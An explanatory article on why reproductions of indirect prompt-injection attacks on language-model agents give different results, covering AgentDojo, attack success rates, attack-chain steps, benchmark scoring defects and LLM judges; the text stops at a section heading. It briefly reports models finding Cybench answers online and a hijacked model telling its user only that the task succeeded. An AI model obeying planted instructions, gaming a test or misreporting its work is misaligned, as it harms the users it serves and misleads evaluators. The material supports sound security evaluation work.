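# Reproducing attacks on language-model agents: why results change with the model, its compression and the machine

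## What an attack demonstration is and what it means to reproduce one

A language-model agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling software tools and reading their results until it has finished a task. Companies sell agents that answer email, book travel and write code. These agents have to read text from strangers, such as web pages, incoming messages and the descriptions that come with third-party tools, and an attacker can plant instructions in that text. If the agent follows them, it acts for the attacker without its owner's knowledge. Security researchers have published many demonstrations of such attacks, against both small models and the best commercial ones.

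Other people then want to repeat a demonstration, to check it or to test a defence. The cheapest way is to use a small local model, which here means an open-weight model (one whose parameters anybody can download) that has up to about 12 billion parameters and runs on the user's own machine. The attack may then fail, partly work, or succeed on one day and not the next. The original result may have been a mistake, the small model may be too weak to do what the attacker wants, or the person repeating the attack may have changed a setting without noticing. Telling these causes apart requires some vocabulary and a clear understanding of what the original demonstration was claimed to show.

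### From a request to a tool call

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words, coded as integers) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again until the reply is complete. This process cannot send an email or open a file, so an agent needs a second piece of software around the model to carry out such actions.

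Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for OpenAI's coding agent. The software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer for the user or a tool call, structured output that names a function and its arguments. If it returns a tool call, the software executes it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final answer. The prompt grows with every step and can exceed the context window, the maximum number of tokens, input and output together, that the model can handle in one query.

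A few settings affect how this runs on a particular machine. A chat template is the model-specific markup that turns system, user and tool messages into one sequence of tokens. Temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one. People usually set it to zero to request greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most probable token. Quantisation stores a model's weights (its parameters) in fewer bits, for instance 4 instead of 16, to reduce the memory it needs.

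In an invented example, Marta asks her agent what time choir practice starts on Thursday. The prompt holds her question and descriptions of three tools, one each for searching her mail, opening a message and creating calendar entries. The model returns a call to the search tool, and the software runs it and adds a list of subject lines to the prompt. The model then returns a second call, to open the choir's newsletter. The newsletter gives the time, seven o'clock. Further down, a prankster in the choir has added a line asking any assistant program that processes the message to put "Buy a cactus" in the calendar for Friday.

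The software appends the whole newsletter to the prompt, including the prank. On the next query, the model returns a call to the calendar tool with the title "Buy a cactus" and Friday's date. The call is well formed, so the software executes it. The software then queries the model again, and the model returns a message saying that practice starts at seven. Marta gets the correct answer, but her calendar now contains an event she didn't ask for.

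The hijack happened when the model produced the calendar call. If it had only written that it would add the entry, without a call that the software could run, the calendar would not have changed.

### Why planted text can redirect an agent

Researchers call the prank an indirect prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in content the agent reads while doing its user's task. The prankster wrote something that Marta's agent was likely to open, without interacting with the agent directly.

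Older software has a similar weakness, SQL injection, which has a good fix. An attacker types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a name on a web form, and a vulnerable program runs them. Programmers prevent this by passing the data separately, so the database never runs it as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that language models have no such fix, because a model takes in instructions and data as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. Developers can train a model to give planted instructions less weight, which makes a hijack less likely but still possible.

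The chat template labels Marta's newsletter as tool output, but the label is just more tokens in the same sequence. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) point out in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that nothing in the model's architecture enforces it.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how little a role label can affect how a model interprets text. The researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markup for different roles, such as system, user and tool, and trained a simple classifier to tell the roles apart from the model's internal activations. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markup. They then tested it on text that was written like a user's request but sat inside a tool result, and it mostly classified the text as the user's.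 Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where this role confusion was lowest and 70% of the time where it was highest. The researchers measured the confusion before the model had generated any tokens.

If models rely this heavily on style to identify a user's request, one model may treat a piece of text as a request when another does not. That would be one ordinary reason for an attack to work in the original paper and fail in a reproduction, even when neither team made a mistake.

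### AgentDojo and the two rates

Marta's cactus shows that something can happen to one agent on one occasion. To find out how often it happens, researchers need many such episodes and an automatic way to score them. Most of them use *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a harness built at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. A harness is software that sets up test scenarios, runs the agent and scores the outcome.

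AgentDojo simulates four environments. Each has a state, such as an inbox full of dummy messages or a bank account with past payments, and a set of tools that read or change it. A user task is an ordinary request. An injection task is an attacker's goal, for example sending money to a certain account. The harness pairs every user task in an environment with every injection task there, and puts the attack text in a spot that an outsider could plausibly write to and that the agent will open in the course of the user task. The first version contained 629 such pairs:

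| Environment | What it simulates | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | email, calendar, cloud drive | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | team chat, web pages, files | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | flights, hotels, restaurants, car rentals | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | payments and statements | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| All four | | 97 | 27 | 629 |

After each run, a small program inspects the state of the environment. In Marta's case, it would check the calendar for a cactus and ignore whatever the agent wrote to her. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using another language model to judge the outcome, because an injection good enough to hijack the agent might hijack the judge too.

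The benchmark is still heavily used. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers through all four environments at temperature zero. By June 2026, Hofer and colleagues had counted more than 900 pairs.

Two of its measures matter most for reproduction. Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts in which the attacker's goal is achieved, under a stated scoring rule. Suppose a small test pairs each of 10 user tasks with each of 4 injection tasks, which gives 40 attack attempts. Agent A completes 8 of the 10 user tasks, so its benign utility is 80%. The attacker succeeds in 10 of the 40 attempts, so the ASR is 25%. Agent B completes 2 of the 10 user tasks, and the attacker succeeds in 1 of the 40 attempts, so its benign utility is 20%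 and its ASR is 2.5%.

Agent B's tenfold lower attack success rate (ASR) may reflect only that it can rarely create a calendar entry for anyone, whether its owner or an attacker. An ASR is almost impossible to interpret without the agent's benign utility reported beside it.

An average over all pairs also hides large differences between tasks. When Debenedetti and colleagues attacked OpenAI's GPT-4o, 92% of attacks in the Slack environment succeeded, while one injection task in the travel environment never did. That task required the agent to book an expensive hotel and email out the user's personal data, and the agent often did only one of the two. Someone who repeats the experiment on a handful of tasks could therefore get a success rate almost anywhere between 0% and 92%.

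### Repeating, reproducing, replicating

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed. Its *Artifact Review and Badging* defines repeatability as the same team getting the same result again with the same setup. *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) gives ACM's current definitions of two related terms. Reproducibility means that a different team gets the result with the same setup, using the original authors' code and data. Replicability means that a different team gets it with a different setup, using materials it developed entirely by itself. Before 2020, ACM's definitions of these two terms were swapped, so a result called "replicated" in an older paper may be called "reproduced" in a newer one.

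None of the three requires identical numbers. ACM asks that results agree within a tolerance suited to the kind of experiment, and in particular that any differences not change the paper's main claims.

Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* re-implements the benchmark in a public library of AI tests. Its maintainers ran the same dated version of GPT-4o as the original leaderboard, against an attack of the same name. Benign utility barely changed, from 69.07% to 68.8%, but the ASR fell from 47.69% to 31.4%, with a stated uncertainty of 1.5 points. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two ASRs were much closer, at 7.31% and 8.5%.

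The larger task set may explain part of the GPT-4o gap. The leaderboard figure of 47.69% equals 300 successes in 629 pairs, so that result evidently used the first version of the tasks. The task lists in Inspect Evals give 944 pairs, mainly because the workspace now has 14 injection tasks instead of 6. If the attack had succeeded on the same 300 pairs and none of the new ones, the rate would have dropped to 31.8% without any change in GPT-4o. The larger task set probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though. Claude's rate rose slightly with the same enlargement, so the attack can't have failed on the new tasks against every model. The re-implementation also has its own code for the agent loop, and the two GPT-4o runs were a year apart. In ACM's terms, the exercise falls somewhere between a reproduction and a replication. It still found GPT-4o much easier to hijack than Claude 3.7 Sonnet,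 but it did not confirm that about half of these attacks succeed against GPT-4o.

ACM's terms differ in whether the team and the apparatus change. They are based on the assumption that everyone is measuring the same thing, or at least a similar one. Most of the problems in reproducing results with language models come from that assumption.

*The same model name at a later date.* A team that reruns its own script against a hosted model is testing repeatability only if the name still leads to the same model. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) records that since 8 October 2026 Google has redirected requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. The switch appears in the changelog but not in the model's response. Open-weight models can also change when somebody else hosts them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) sampled 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and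 found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. Unless the team can establish which model answered its requests, a different result is a measurement of an unknown model and isn't evidence for or against the earlier result. Running downloaded weights locally avoids this problem.

Someone repeating an attack may have the authors' code, prompts and tasks, and a model of the same name with its weights quantised to 4 bits. Quantisation rounds the weights, so the program runs different numbers from the ones the authors ran, and the operating conditions that ACM wants held fixed have changed. The 4-bit run is therefore better treated as a test of whether the result holds after compression than as a reproduction. If the attack still works, the finding looks more robust. If it fails, the next step is to run the model at its original precision on the same machine, because until then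 nobody can say whether the compression or something else made the difference.

*Rewording the same attack idea for another model* is the furthest from the original, since both the attack text and the target are new. As in replication, the second team makes its own materials, but it tests the broader claim that this kind of attack works on this kind of model. Small changes in wording matter a lot. In one experiment by Debenedetti and colleagues, an attack on GPT-4o succeeded 45.8% of the time with a neutral form of address and 23.7% of the time when addressed to "Claude". The effort put into developing the attack matters even more. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that the best existing attack hijacked an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 11% of cases, while new attacks that red teamers developed against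 that model reached 81%. A reworded attack may therefore fail only because it was reworded poorly.

### "This can happen" and "this happens 60% of the time"

People use attack demonstrations to support two kinds of claim, which readers often confuse. An existence claim is that an attack can succeed against some agent in some configuration, and one real success is enough to establish it. A rate claim is that attacks succeed in a certain share of cases, which takes much more evidence to establish.

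*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains what must be specified before an attack success rate can be interpreted. It discusses jailbreaks, in which a user coaxes a chatbot into producing forbidden content, but the reasoning also applies to attacks on agents. "Our attacks succeeded in 65 of 100 tries" describes what happened in one experiment. "This attack works 65% of the time" is an inference from those tries to a larger population of attacks, and it has a meaning only once somebody has specified that population. The paper asks for a success criterion, a distribution of attacker goals, the conditions under which the attacker works, and a rule for combining individual outcomes into one number. The combining rule alone can change a result considerably. CAISI's average success rate on five injection tasks rose from 57% to 80% when it allowed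 25 attempts at each attack instead of one.

A public competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI supports both kinds of claim. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and hijacked every model. This is very strong support for an existence claim. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the organisers later ran a selection of 2,679 successful attacks against all the models, the rates for these two were 2.5% and 45%. Both pairs of rates are valid, but the first covers everything participants tried, including poor attacks, and the second covers only attacks that had already succeeded against at least one model. Anyone trying to reproduce the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro would need to know which of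 these sets of attacks to sample from.

So what does a failed repetition show? Suppose a paper reports that an attack succeeds 60% of the time, and somebody runs it ten times in the same setup without a single success. If the 60% were right and the runs independent, the chance of this would be 0.4 to the tenth power, about one in ten thousand. Either the rate is wrong or the setup was not the same after all. Now suppose the paper claimed only that the attack can work, and that the true rate is 5%. Ten failures in a row then have a probability of 0.95 to the tenth power, or 60%. They are the expected outcome and leave the existence claim where it was. (Independence is itself a strong assumption. Ten runs with greedy decoding on one machine may amount to little more than one run.)

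The competition data suggest that this is common. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. At least half succeeded again on the Claude and GPT models, but even there a single retry of a genuine attack could easily have failed.

A failure on a different model, or on a compressed copy, is even weaker evidence against the original claim. It is evidence about how widely the attack works, and a paper that reported success on one named model may have made no claim about that. To refute an existence claim, a critic has to show that the original run did not succeed, for instance because the log contains no executed tool call, or because the scoring program counted as a success something the attacker did not want.

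## The steps an attack must complete, and how scoring errors hide failures

An attack on an agent must complete several steps before it has any effect in the world, and it can fail at any of them. The attack success rate (ASR) counts only the attempts that completed every step, so it doesn't show where the others failed. If the scoring program has an error, the ASR may also miscount the successes.

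### Five steps and one product

In the invented choir example, the prank had to complete five steps to put a cactus in Marta's calendar:

1. *Placement.* The planted instruction, which security researchers call the payload, is actually in the newsletter.
2. *Reading.* The agent opens the newsletter before it finishes its task, so the payload enters the prompt.
3. *Following.* The model treats the payload as something to do.
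4. *A valid call.* The model emits a tool call that the software can run, with the right function and the right arguments (the calendar tool, "Buy a cactus", Friday).
5. *Effect.* The software executes the call, and the entry appears in the calendar.

The ASR is the product of five probabilities, one for each step:

ASR = P(placed) × P(read | placed) × P(followed | read) × P(valid call | followed) × P(effect | valid call)

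The vertical bar means "given that", so each factor covers only the attempts that completed the step before. This is the chain rule of probability, which holds exactly even if the steps are not independent.

Two agents can have the same ASR but fail at different steps. In a hypothetical example, each agent faces 100 attacks in which placement and effect always work. The weak agent reads the payload in 95 attempts, follows it in 38 of those and produces a valid call in 19 of those, so its ASR is 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.19. The strong agent reads the payload all 100 times, follows it 19 times and produces a valid call each time, so its ASR is 1.00 × 0.19 × 1.00 = 0.19. The weak agent follows planted instructions about twice as often, but half of the resulting calls are invalid. Fixing its tool-call format so that every call worked would double its ASR to 38%. The same fix would not change the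 strong agent's ASR.

The hardest step to observe is whether the model tries to follow the payload. A log records which documents the agent opened and which calls it made. If the model makes no call, researchers often can't tell from the log whether it ignored the payload or tried to follow it and failed. They need a separate test of whether the model can make such calls at all.

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, published counts for a real chain. In a public challenge, participants wrote emails meant to make an email assistant send a certain message to a certain address. The assistant ran on either Phi-3-medium, an open-weight model, or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and several defences tried to detect the attack emails, which adds a step to the chain. These are the rounded counts for the first phase:

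| Stage reached | Emails | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 371,000 | |
| Retrieved, so that the model could read it | 362,000 | 98% |
| Not detected by the defences | 180,000 | 50% |
| Email tool called | 7,200 | 4% |
| Right address | 6,100 | 85% |
| Right content | 3,000 | 49% |

Multiplying the shares gives 0.8%. Half of the emails that triggered a call to the tool with the right address still failed because the content was wrong. A scoring program that accepted any call to the email tool would have counted 7,200 successes, more than twice the real number.

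These data also show why the factors have to be conditional. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) re-analysed the submissions in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* and found that, of all emails, about half escaped detection and 11% triggered the tool. Multiplying these two shares gives 5.6%, but only 1.9% of the emails did both. Emails that the defences caught triggered the tool much more often (34,000 of 183,000, or 19%) than emails that got past them (4%). Abdelnabi and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between evading detection and achieving the attacker's goal.

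*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that 66 of 86 papers had an attack success rate or an equivalent score as their main result, but that these scores measured different steps of an attack. One of them, the "injection success rate", counts malicious records that enter an agent's memory, whether or not the agent acts on them.

### Attacks that stop before the model decides anything

An agent can avoid a payload by finishing early. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) tested 20 scenarios with the payload placed at each of the agent's first five turns. Up to the third turn, each turn of delay cut the odds of success to about a third of their previous value, and no attack succeeded at the fourth or fifth. The main reason was that many tasks ended before the agent reached the payload. Repeating the experiment with an agent that needs fewer turns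 could therefore produce a lower ASR even if the model is just as likely to follow planted instructions that it reads.

WASP, a benchmark of attacks on web-browsing agents, has a related weakness. In its original form, the agent has to post a fixed comment on an issue (a problem report in a software project), and the payload sits in the issue's description. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that the agent can do this without reading the description, and replaces the task with one in which the correct comment depends on what the description contains. WASP's attacks also stop at a late step. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes that they partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but that the agents failed to finish what the attacker wanted, which WASP's developers called "security by incompetence".

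*Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, 2026) traced where attacks stopped by putting a random marker in each payload and searching every tool call for it. All five models in the study read the payload in every attacked run. In one scenario, a first agent summarised a poisoned web page into a shared memory, and a second agent wrote a report from that memory. With GPT-4o-mini, the marker survived into the second agent's outgoing report in all 8 runs. With two Claude models, the marker never entered the memory in 40 runs, so the payload never reached the second agent. An attack success rate of zero for the second agent would not show whether the first agent had dropped the payload or the second had refused it.

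DeepSeek Chat followed the payload in 8 of 8 runs when it arrived in a tool result, and in 0 of 24 when the attacker had put it in the agent's memory beforehand. Its overall attack success rate of 25% obscures this difference. Wang's groups are small, and the method's markers can't track an instruction that the model rewrites in its own words.

Researchers sometimes skip the early steps on purpose. In *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), some attacks had to change an agent's stored files before the agent could act on them. The researchers made some of these changes themselves and measured how often the agent then took the harmful action. This is a good way to study a late step, but the resulting rate is conditional on the files having been changed, so quoting it as an ASR overstates the danger.

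### Shaw's audit of a benchmark

In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, independent researcher Shaw (September 2026) audited an existing benchmark for indirect prompt injection, which the paper does not name, and the harness that ran it. Shaw found that the scoring had gone wrong and identified four defects, all of which produced believable numbers.

Most of the payloads never reached the agent. The harness inserted a payload only if the scenario's free-text description of where it should go matched one of four fixed phrases. Otherwise it inserted nothing and gave no error. The description matched none of the phrases in 39 of the 43 attack scenarios, but the harness ran them anyway and counted each as an attack attempt. In those runs the agent saw only the default contents of a shared environment, so the published rate was for a single crude payload repeated dozens of times.

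A missing payload should lower the ASR, because the attack has failed at the first step. In this benchmark it might not, because of the second defect. The harness counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used a tool the attacker wanted it to use, whatever the arguments, and the user's own task often required the same tool. Suppose Marta had asked her agent to put Thursday's choir practice in her calendar. If the agent makes the correct entry and ignores the cactus, a harness of this kind still records a hijack, as it would if the prankster had never written anything.

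Shaw measured this error by scoring 258 stored attack runs twice. The runs came from two models, with and without defences, on a corrected version of the benchmark. Scoring by tool name alone counted 56 runs (21.7%) as successful attacks, while scoring by tool name and arguments counted 3 (1.2%). The cruder rule therefore wrongly counted 53 runs as hijacks. Those 53 errors are beyond doubt, but the eighteenfold inflation that Shaw reports rests on only three genuine successes and could easily have come out differently.

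The harness also attributed failures to defences that hadn't caused them. It estimated how often a defence blocked legitimate work by counting the ordinary tasks that the agent failed to complete. Many of these tasks referred to files and emails that the shared environment didn't contain, so the agent would get a "file not found" error and the harness would record over-blocking. A model that couldn't make tool calls at all got the worst possible score. One visible sign of the error was that agents with no defence also had a high over-blocking rate, although there was no defence to block their work. In Shaw's 282 runs of ordinary tasks, counting these other causes separately reduced the rate from 10.3% to 6.7%.

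Nobody could have found these defects from the stored results, because the harness kept only overall percentages and no traces, which are step-by-step records of each run's tool calls, arguments and outcomes. Shaw found the defects by comparing the source code with the scenario data. The missing records also affected the statistics, because the original analysis reconstructed counts from rounded percentages to test for significance.

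### How 62.8% became 0 of 43

The small local model llama3.1:8b had a reported attack success rate (ASR) of 62.8% under the audited harness. Shaw ran all 43 attacks against it with a corrected harness, and none succeeded.

The traces show that most attacks failed after the model read the injected text. The corrected harness placed all 43 payloads, and the model called the tool that returned the injected text in 41 scenarios, so P(read | placed) was 41/43, or 0.95. It then made no call that met the attacker's conditions. The model could evidently use tools, since it made valid calls in all 10 very simple tool tasks and completed the user's request in 11 of 12 scenarios without an attack and in 72% of those with one.

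Shaw concludes that the model read the payloads and could have followed them, but did not. The evidence favours this reading but doesn't quite settle it. The payloads were subtle and needed several steps, and success on ten trivial tasks is weak evidence that an 8-billion-parameter model could complete them. The scores on the users' tasks are also less reliable than they look, because Shaw's harness counts a task as complete if the agent called every required tool, without checking the arguments. The audit criticises the same shortcut in the scoring of attacks.

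The drop to zero also combines the effects of two changes. The old harness mostly presented one crude payload and scored by tool name, while the new one presented 43 different payloads and scored by the tool's arguments. Without traces from the old runs, nobody can tell how many of the original 27 "successes" (62.8% of 43) were real, and the crude payload may well have hijacked the model some of the time. Shaw claims only that the reported vulnerability does not reproduce under a valid harness, and says this doesn't make the model safe. Zero successes in 43 attempts is also compatible with a true success rate of several per cent.

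A different small model, qwen2.5-coder:7b, failed all 10 of the simple tool tasks, writing free-form text where the software needed a structured call. Its ASR on an attack benchmark would be near zero, so a ranking by ASR would put it among the most secure models. Shaw instead calls its security "unmeasurable". If P(valid call | followed) is zero, the product is zero whatever the value of P(followed | read), so we can't tell from the ASR whether the model follows planted instructions. It might be easy to hijack once its tool calls work.

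An earlier report made the opposite mistake with gemma4:12b, giving it an over-blocking rate of 100% and concluding that the model couldn't use tools. The model had failed because the environment didn't contain what its tasks needed. In Shaw's test, it made valid calls in 10 of 10 tasks.

### A scenario can run without measuring anything

The undelivered payloads caused no error messages, and the software still loaded each scenario, ran the agent and produced a score. Shaw therefore distinguishes scenarios that are valid in form, which the software can load, from scenarios that are valid as measurements. A scenario is valid as a measurement if the payload can reach the agent, the agent can complete the user's task in the given environment, and the attacker's action meets the success condition but legitimate actions do not.

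Shaw's replacement harness enforces this in several ways. Each scenario gives the payload's location as an address the software can look up, such as a specific file, message or database column. If nothing exists at that address, the run stops. Each scenario also has its own mailbox, files and tables, so that ordinary tasks are possible and changes in one scenario can't affect the next.

Success conditions apply to arguments as well as tool names. In Marta's case, the old rule would have been "the agent called the calendar tool", and the new one might be "the agent created an event with 'cactus' in the title". A single executed call must meet every part of the condition, so an ordinary entry for choir practice doesn't count. But a strict match on "cactus" would miss a real hijack if the model wrote "Buy a succulent" instead.

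Before any model runs, the harness checks whether the scenarios are feasible. It rejects a set if a payload's address doesn't resolve, if the attacker's goal refers to a tool or database column that doesn't exist, if a payload is somewhere the user's task will never take the agent, or if the environment lacks something the task requires.

Each run stores a manifest and a trace for every scenario. The manifest records the model, the defence, the time, the versions of the code and its packages, and a cryptographic fingerprint of the scenario set, which reveals any later change to it. The traces let other people apply a new scoring rule to old runs without access to the model, and the comparison between 21.7% and 1.2% depended on them. They also show details that a success rate omits. With no defence, 1 of the 43 attacks succeeded against gpt-5.6-terra, the only large commercial model in the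 study, and the model's reply to the user reported only that the requested task had succeeded.

Shaw's single-author study covers one benchmark, in one domain with five tools for email, files and a database. The attacks were static, meaning nobody adapted them to the defences under test. Shaw has released the harness but is withholding the full attack set and the per-scenario results until the paper's final version is out. Until then, other researchers can adopt the method but can't repeat the exact experiment. Shaw hasn't measured how common the four defects are in other benchmarks.

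### Errors in other benchmarks

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found a similar problem in Agent Security Bench. The agent split each task into two parts and picked tools for each. The harness then added the attacker's tools to the selection, even when the agent hadn't picked them, and counted any use of them as a successful attack. With GPT-4o, the attack success rate was 73.58%. It fell to 9.25% when the researchers let the agent choose freely from the full set of tools, which still included the attacker's.

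This case is more debatable than the one Shaw found. An attacker might manage to get a malicious tool onto an agent's shortlist, and the higher figure would then be relevant. But that figure is a conditional probability, because the harness had already completed part of the attack, and it can't serve as the success rate of planted text. Some of the attacker's tools also did nothing harmful, so not every success under the benchmark's rule was a success for an attacker.

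Agent Security Bench measured usefulness poorly as well. Its tools returned fixed responses regardless of the arguments, and it scored a task by whether the agent had called the expected tools. Llama 70B could get a perfect score by calling every available tool at every step. InjecAgent, another widely used benchmark, reports an attack success rate but doesn't measure usefulness.

In AgentDojo, the errors that Bhagwatkar and colleagues found mainly affected utility under attack, the share of user tasks the agent completes during an attack. Some payloads overwrote information the agent needed, such as the items and amounts on a bill it had to pay, so the agent failed the task even if it ignored the attack. Some checks were also too strict. One required a colleague's inbox to contain exactly one new message, so an agent that sent the correct message plus another failed. After the researchers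 fixed such problems, GPT-4o's utility under attack rose from 60.87% to 72.19%.

CAISI, part of the US standards institute NIST, also fixed several bugs in AgentDojo's default attack scenarios before running its own tests. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a public version of the benchmark, fixes bugs in the task suites. Two runs of AgentDojo can therefore use different bug fixes as well as different numbers of tasks.

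Stored transcripts can reveal errors that no check of the final state would catch. NIST reports that CAISI's staff found four cases, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, in which a model solved an exercise on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, by finding the answer online. The scoring program accepted the answers because they were correct, but they didn't measure hacking ability.

### When a language model does the scoring

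A program can check arguments or the final state only if researchers can specify in advance what counts as success. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) compared five benchmarks, four of which rely mainly on such fixed checks. For open-ended tasks, researchers often have another language model, called a judge, read the transcript and decide whether the attack succeeded.

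A judge can be consistent and still wrong. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop. Nobody attacked the agents, but some broke the company's rules, for instance by cancelling a reservation the policy protected. A judge that read the same conversation twice gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's check of the database only 56.2% of the time. Human annotators confirmed 11 conversations in which the agent had made a forbidden change. The judge passed 10 or all 11 of them, depending on what information it had, and a stronger judge passed 6. When Im gave the stronger judge the policy document, it caught all 11 but wrongly failed most of the conversations in which the agent had acted correctly.

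A very simple program also caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a database change with whether one had occurred. It had an unfair advantage because it took the required outcome from the benchmark's answer key, which no real company has. It would also miss a change to the wrong reservation if the task called for some change. Even so, the judges overlooked completed actions that were plainly visible in the record of database writes.

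*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of scoring actual attacks on agents that worked through a command line. A judge (GPT-4o-mini) and a set of fixed rules, which checked for evidence such as a stolen file or an altered password, each scored 41,824 attacked runs. They disagreed on 10.8% of the runs. In about three quarters of these, only the judge flagged a hijack, often because the agent had begun to follow the payload without producing the result the attacker wanted. In the rest, only the rules flagged one, often because the agent had used a tool it needed for its task in a way that happened to match the attack's pattern. This is a milder form of the tool-name error that Shaw found.

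The researchers also had people label 219 runs without seeing the judges' verdicts. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The annotators agreed with each other at 0.85. The majority vote of three judges from different companies agreed with the human consensus at 0.92, but GPT-4o-mini alone reached only 0.53 and missed 24 of the 60 runs that people labelled as hijacks. The sample deliberately included many runs on which the judges disagreed, so a single judge probably does better on typical runs, but using three still looks like a considerable improvement.

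Other studies report better agreement. In *ASPI* (2026), the kappa for whether an attack had succeeded was 0.94 between two judges and 0.91 between judges and humans. In *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a human expert and a judge agreed on 70 of 76 ambiguous runs. Most of the six disputes were about whether the agent had processed the injected content before it stopped, and there was no systematic disagreement about whether it had then started a risky action. Agreement was much lower in *CONSCIENTIA* (2026), a simulation of agents finding their way around New York, where three judges rated how susceptible each agent was to manipulation and their pairwise kappas were 0.13 to 0.30. Judges seem to be more reliable about what an agent did than about what influenced it, so their verdicts on the reading and following steps deserve more caution than their verdicts on a completed call.

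The choice of scorer can change which model looks safest. In *INFUSE*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate of 19 models (3.2%) when the judge scored the runs, but the seventh lowest (11.4%) when the fixed rules were used. Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating even the lower figure as evidence that the model resists attacks, because a spending limit cut its runs short.

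## Model size: inability and resistance

Even when the scoring is correct, an attack can fail for two reasons. *Inability* means that the model can't carry out the injected task, for instance because it loses track after two tool calls or writes calls that the software can't parse. *Resistance* means that the model could carry out the task but doesn't. In the choir example, a resistant agent reads the prank and could create a calendar entry, but only tells Marta when practice starts. An unable agent may try to add the cactus to her calendar but leave out the date, so the calendar looks the same in both cases.

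A model that resists in this sense usually carries on with the user's task, and it doesn't need to detect the attack to do so. Explicit refusals are rare, occurring in at most 1% of attacked runs for each of the 19 models that Nguyen and colleagues tested.

Inability and resistance also disappear under different conditions. An owner can remove inability by installing a better model or fixing the tool-call format, and an attacker can get around it by choosing an easier goal. Resistance can survive all of these changes but fail when the attacker changes the wording.

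Debenedetti and colleagues noted in 2024 that weak models often fail at the attacker's task even when the injection has worked. Later studies show how. In *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), 19% to 35% of Llama 3.1 8B's tool use ended in errors, mostly malformed calls or calls that failed to run, compared with 7% to 12% for the Qwen models. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) manually examined failed attacks on web-browsing agents. Apart from refusals, the attacks failed mainly because agents repeated useless actions until time ran out, got stuck on an unresponsive interface, or tried to use page elements they had misidentified.

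### From a low success rate to "safe"

Written out in full, the argument that a small model is safe because it has a low attack success rate (ASR) needs four premises:

1. The benchmark scored the attacks correctly, and few succeeded.
2. The attacks failed because the model didn't follow the planted instructions.
3. A model that doesn't follow these instructions won't follow others that an attacker might write.
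4. The model will behave in its owner's agent as it did in the benchmark.

Even if the scoring is right, a low ASR alone is no reason to believe that the model resisted the attacker's instructions, since inability would produce the same number. Shaw's separate tests of tool use pointed to resistance in llama3.1:8b, but few papers include that kind of evidence. If the cause was inability, the result shows at most that attacks as difficult as those in the benchmark will mostly fail. An attacker could choose a simpler goal, such as deleting a file or forwarding an email, which may take a single tool call.

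A model that seems nearly immune to one benchmark's attacks can still be vulnerable to others. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested instructions planted in tool descriptions. Qwen3 8B, with its reasoning mode on, had an ASR of 0.1% when the instructions came from an older benchmark and had been written for tool results, but 41.8% when they were written for tool descriptions.

The owner's agent may also differ from the benchmark's. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of task and attack that had hijacked a model in a simple command-line agent and replayed them, with the same model, in two commercial coding agents. Only 102 (22%) worked again. Part of this drop is a selection effect, because an attack that succeeded once by luck would often fail on a second try even in the original agent. But attack success rates evidently depend on the harness as well as the model, and a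 model can be more or less vulnerable in its owner's harness than in the benchmark's.

Inability does offer some protection. An agent that can't make bank transfers can't make one for a thief, but it can't pay its owner's rent either. If the owner fixes the agent so that it can pay the rent, it will also be able to send money to a thief.

### Fifteen open-weight models under one attack

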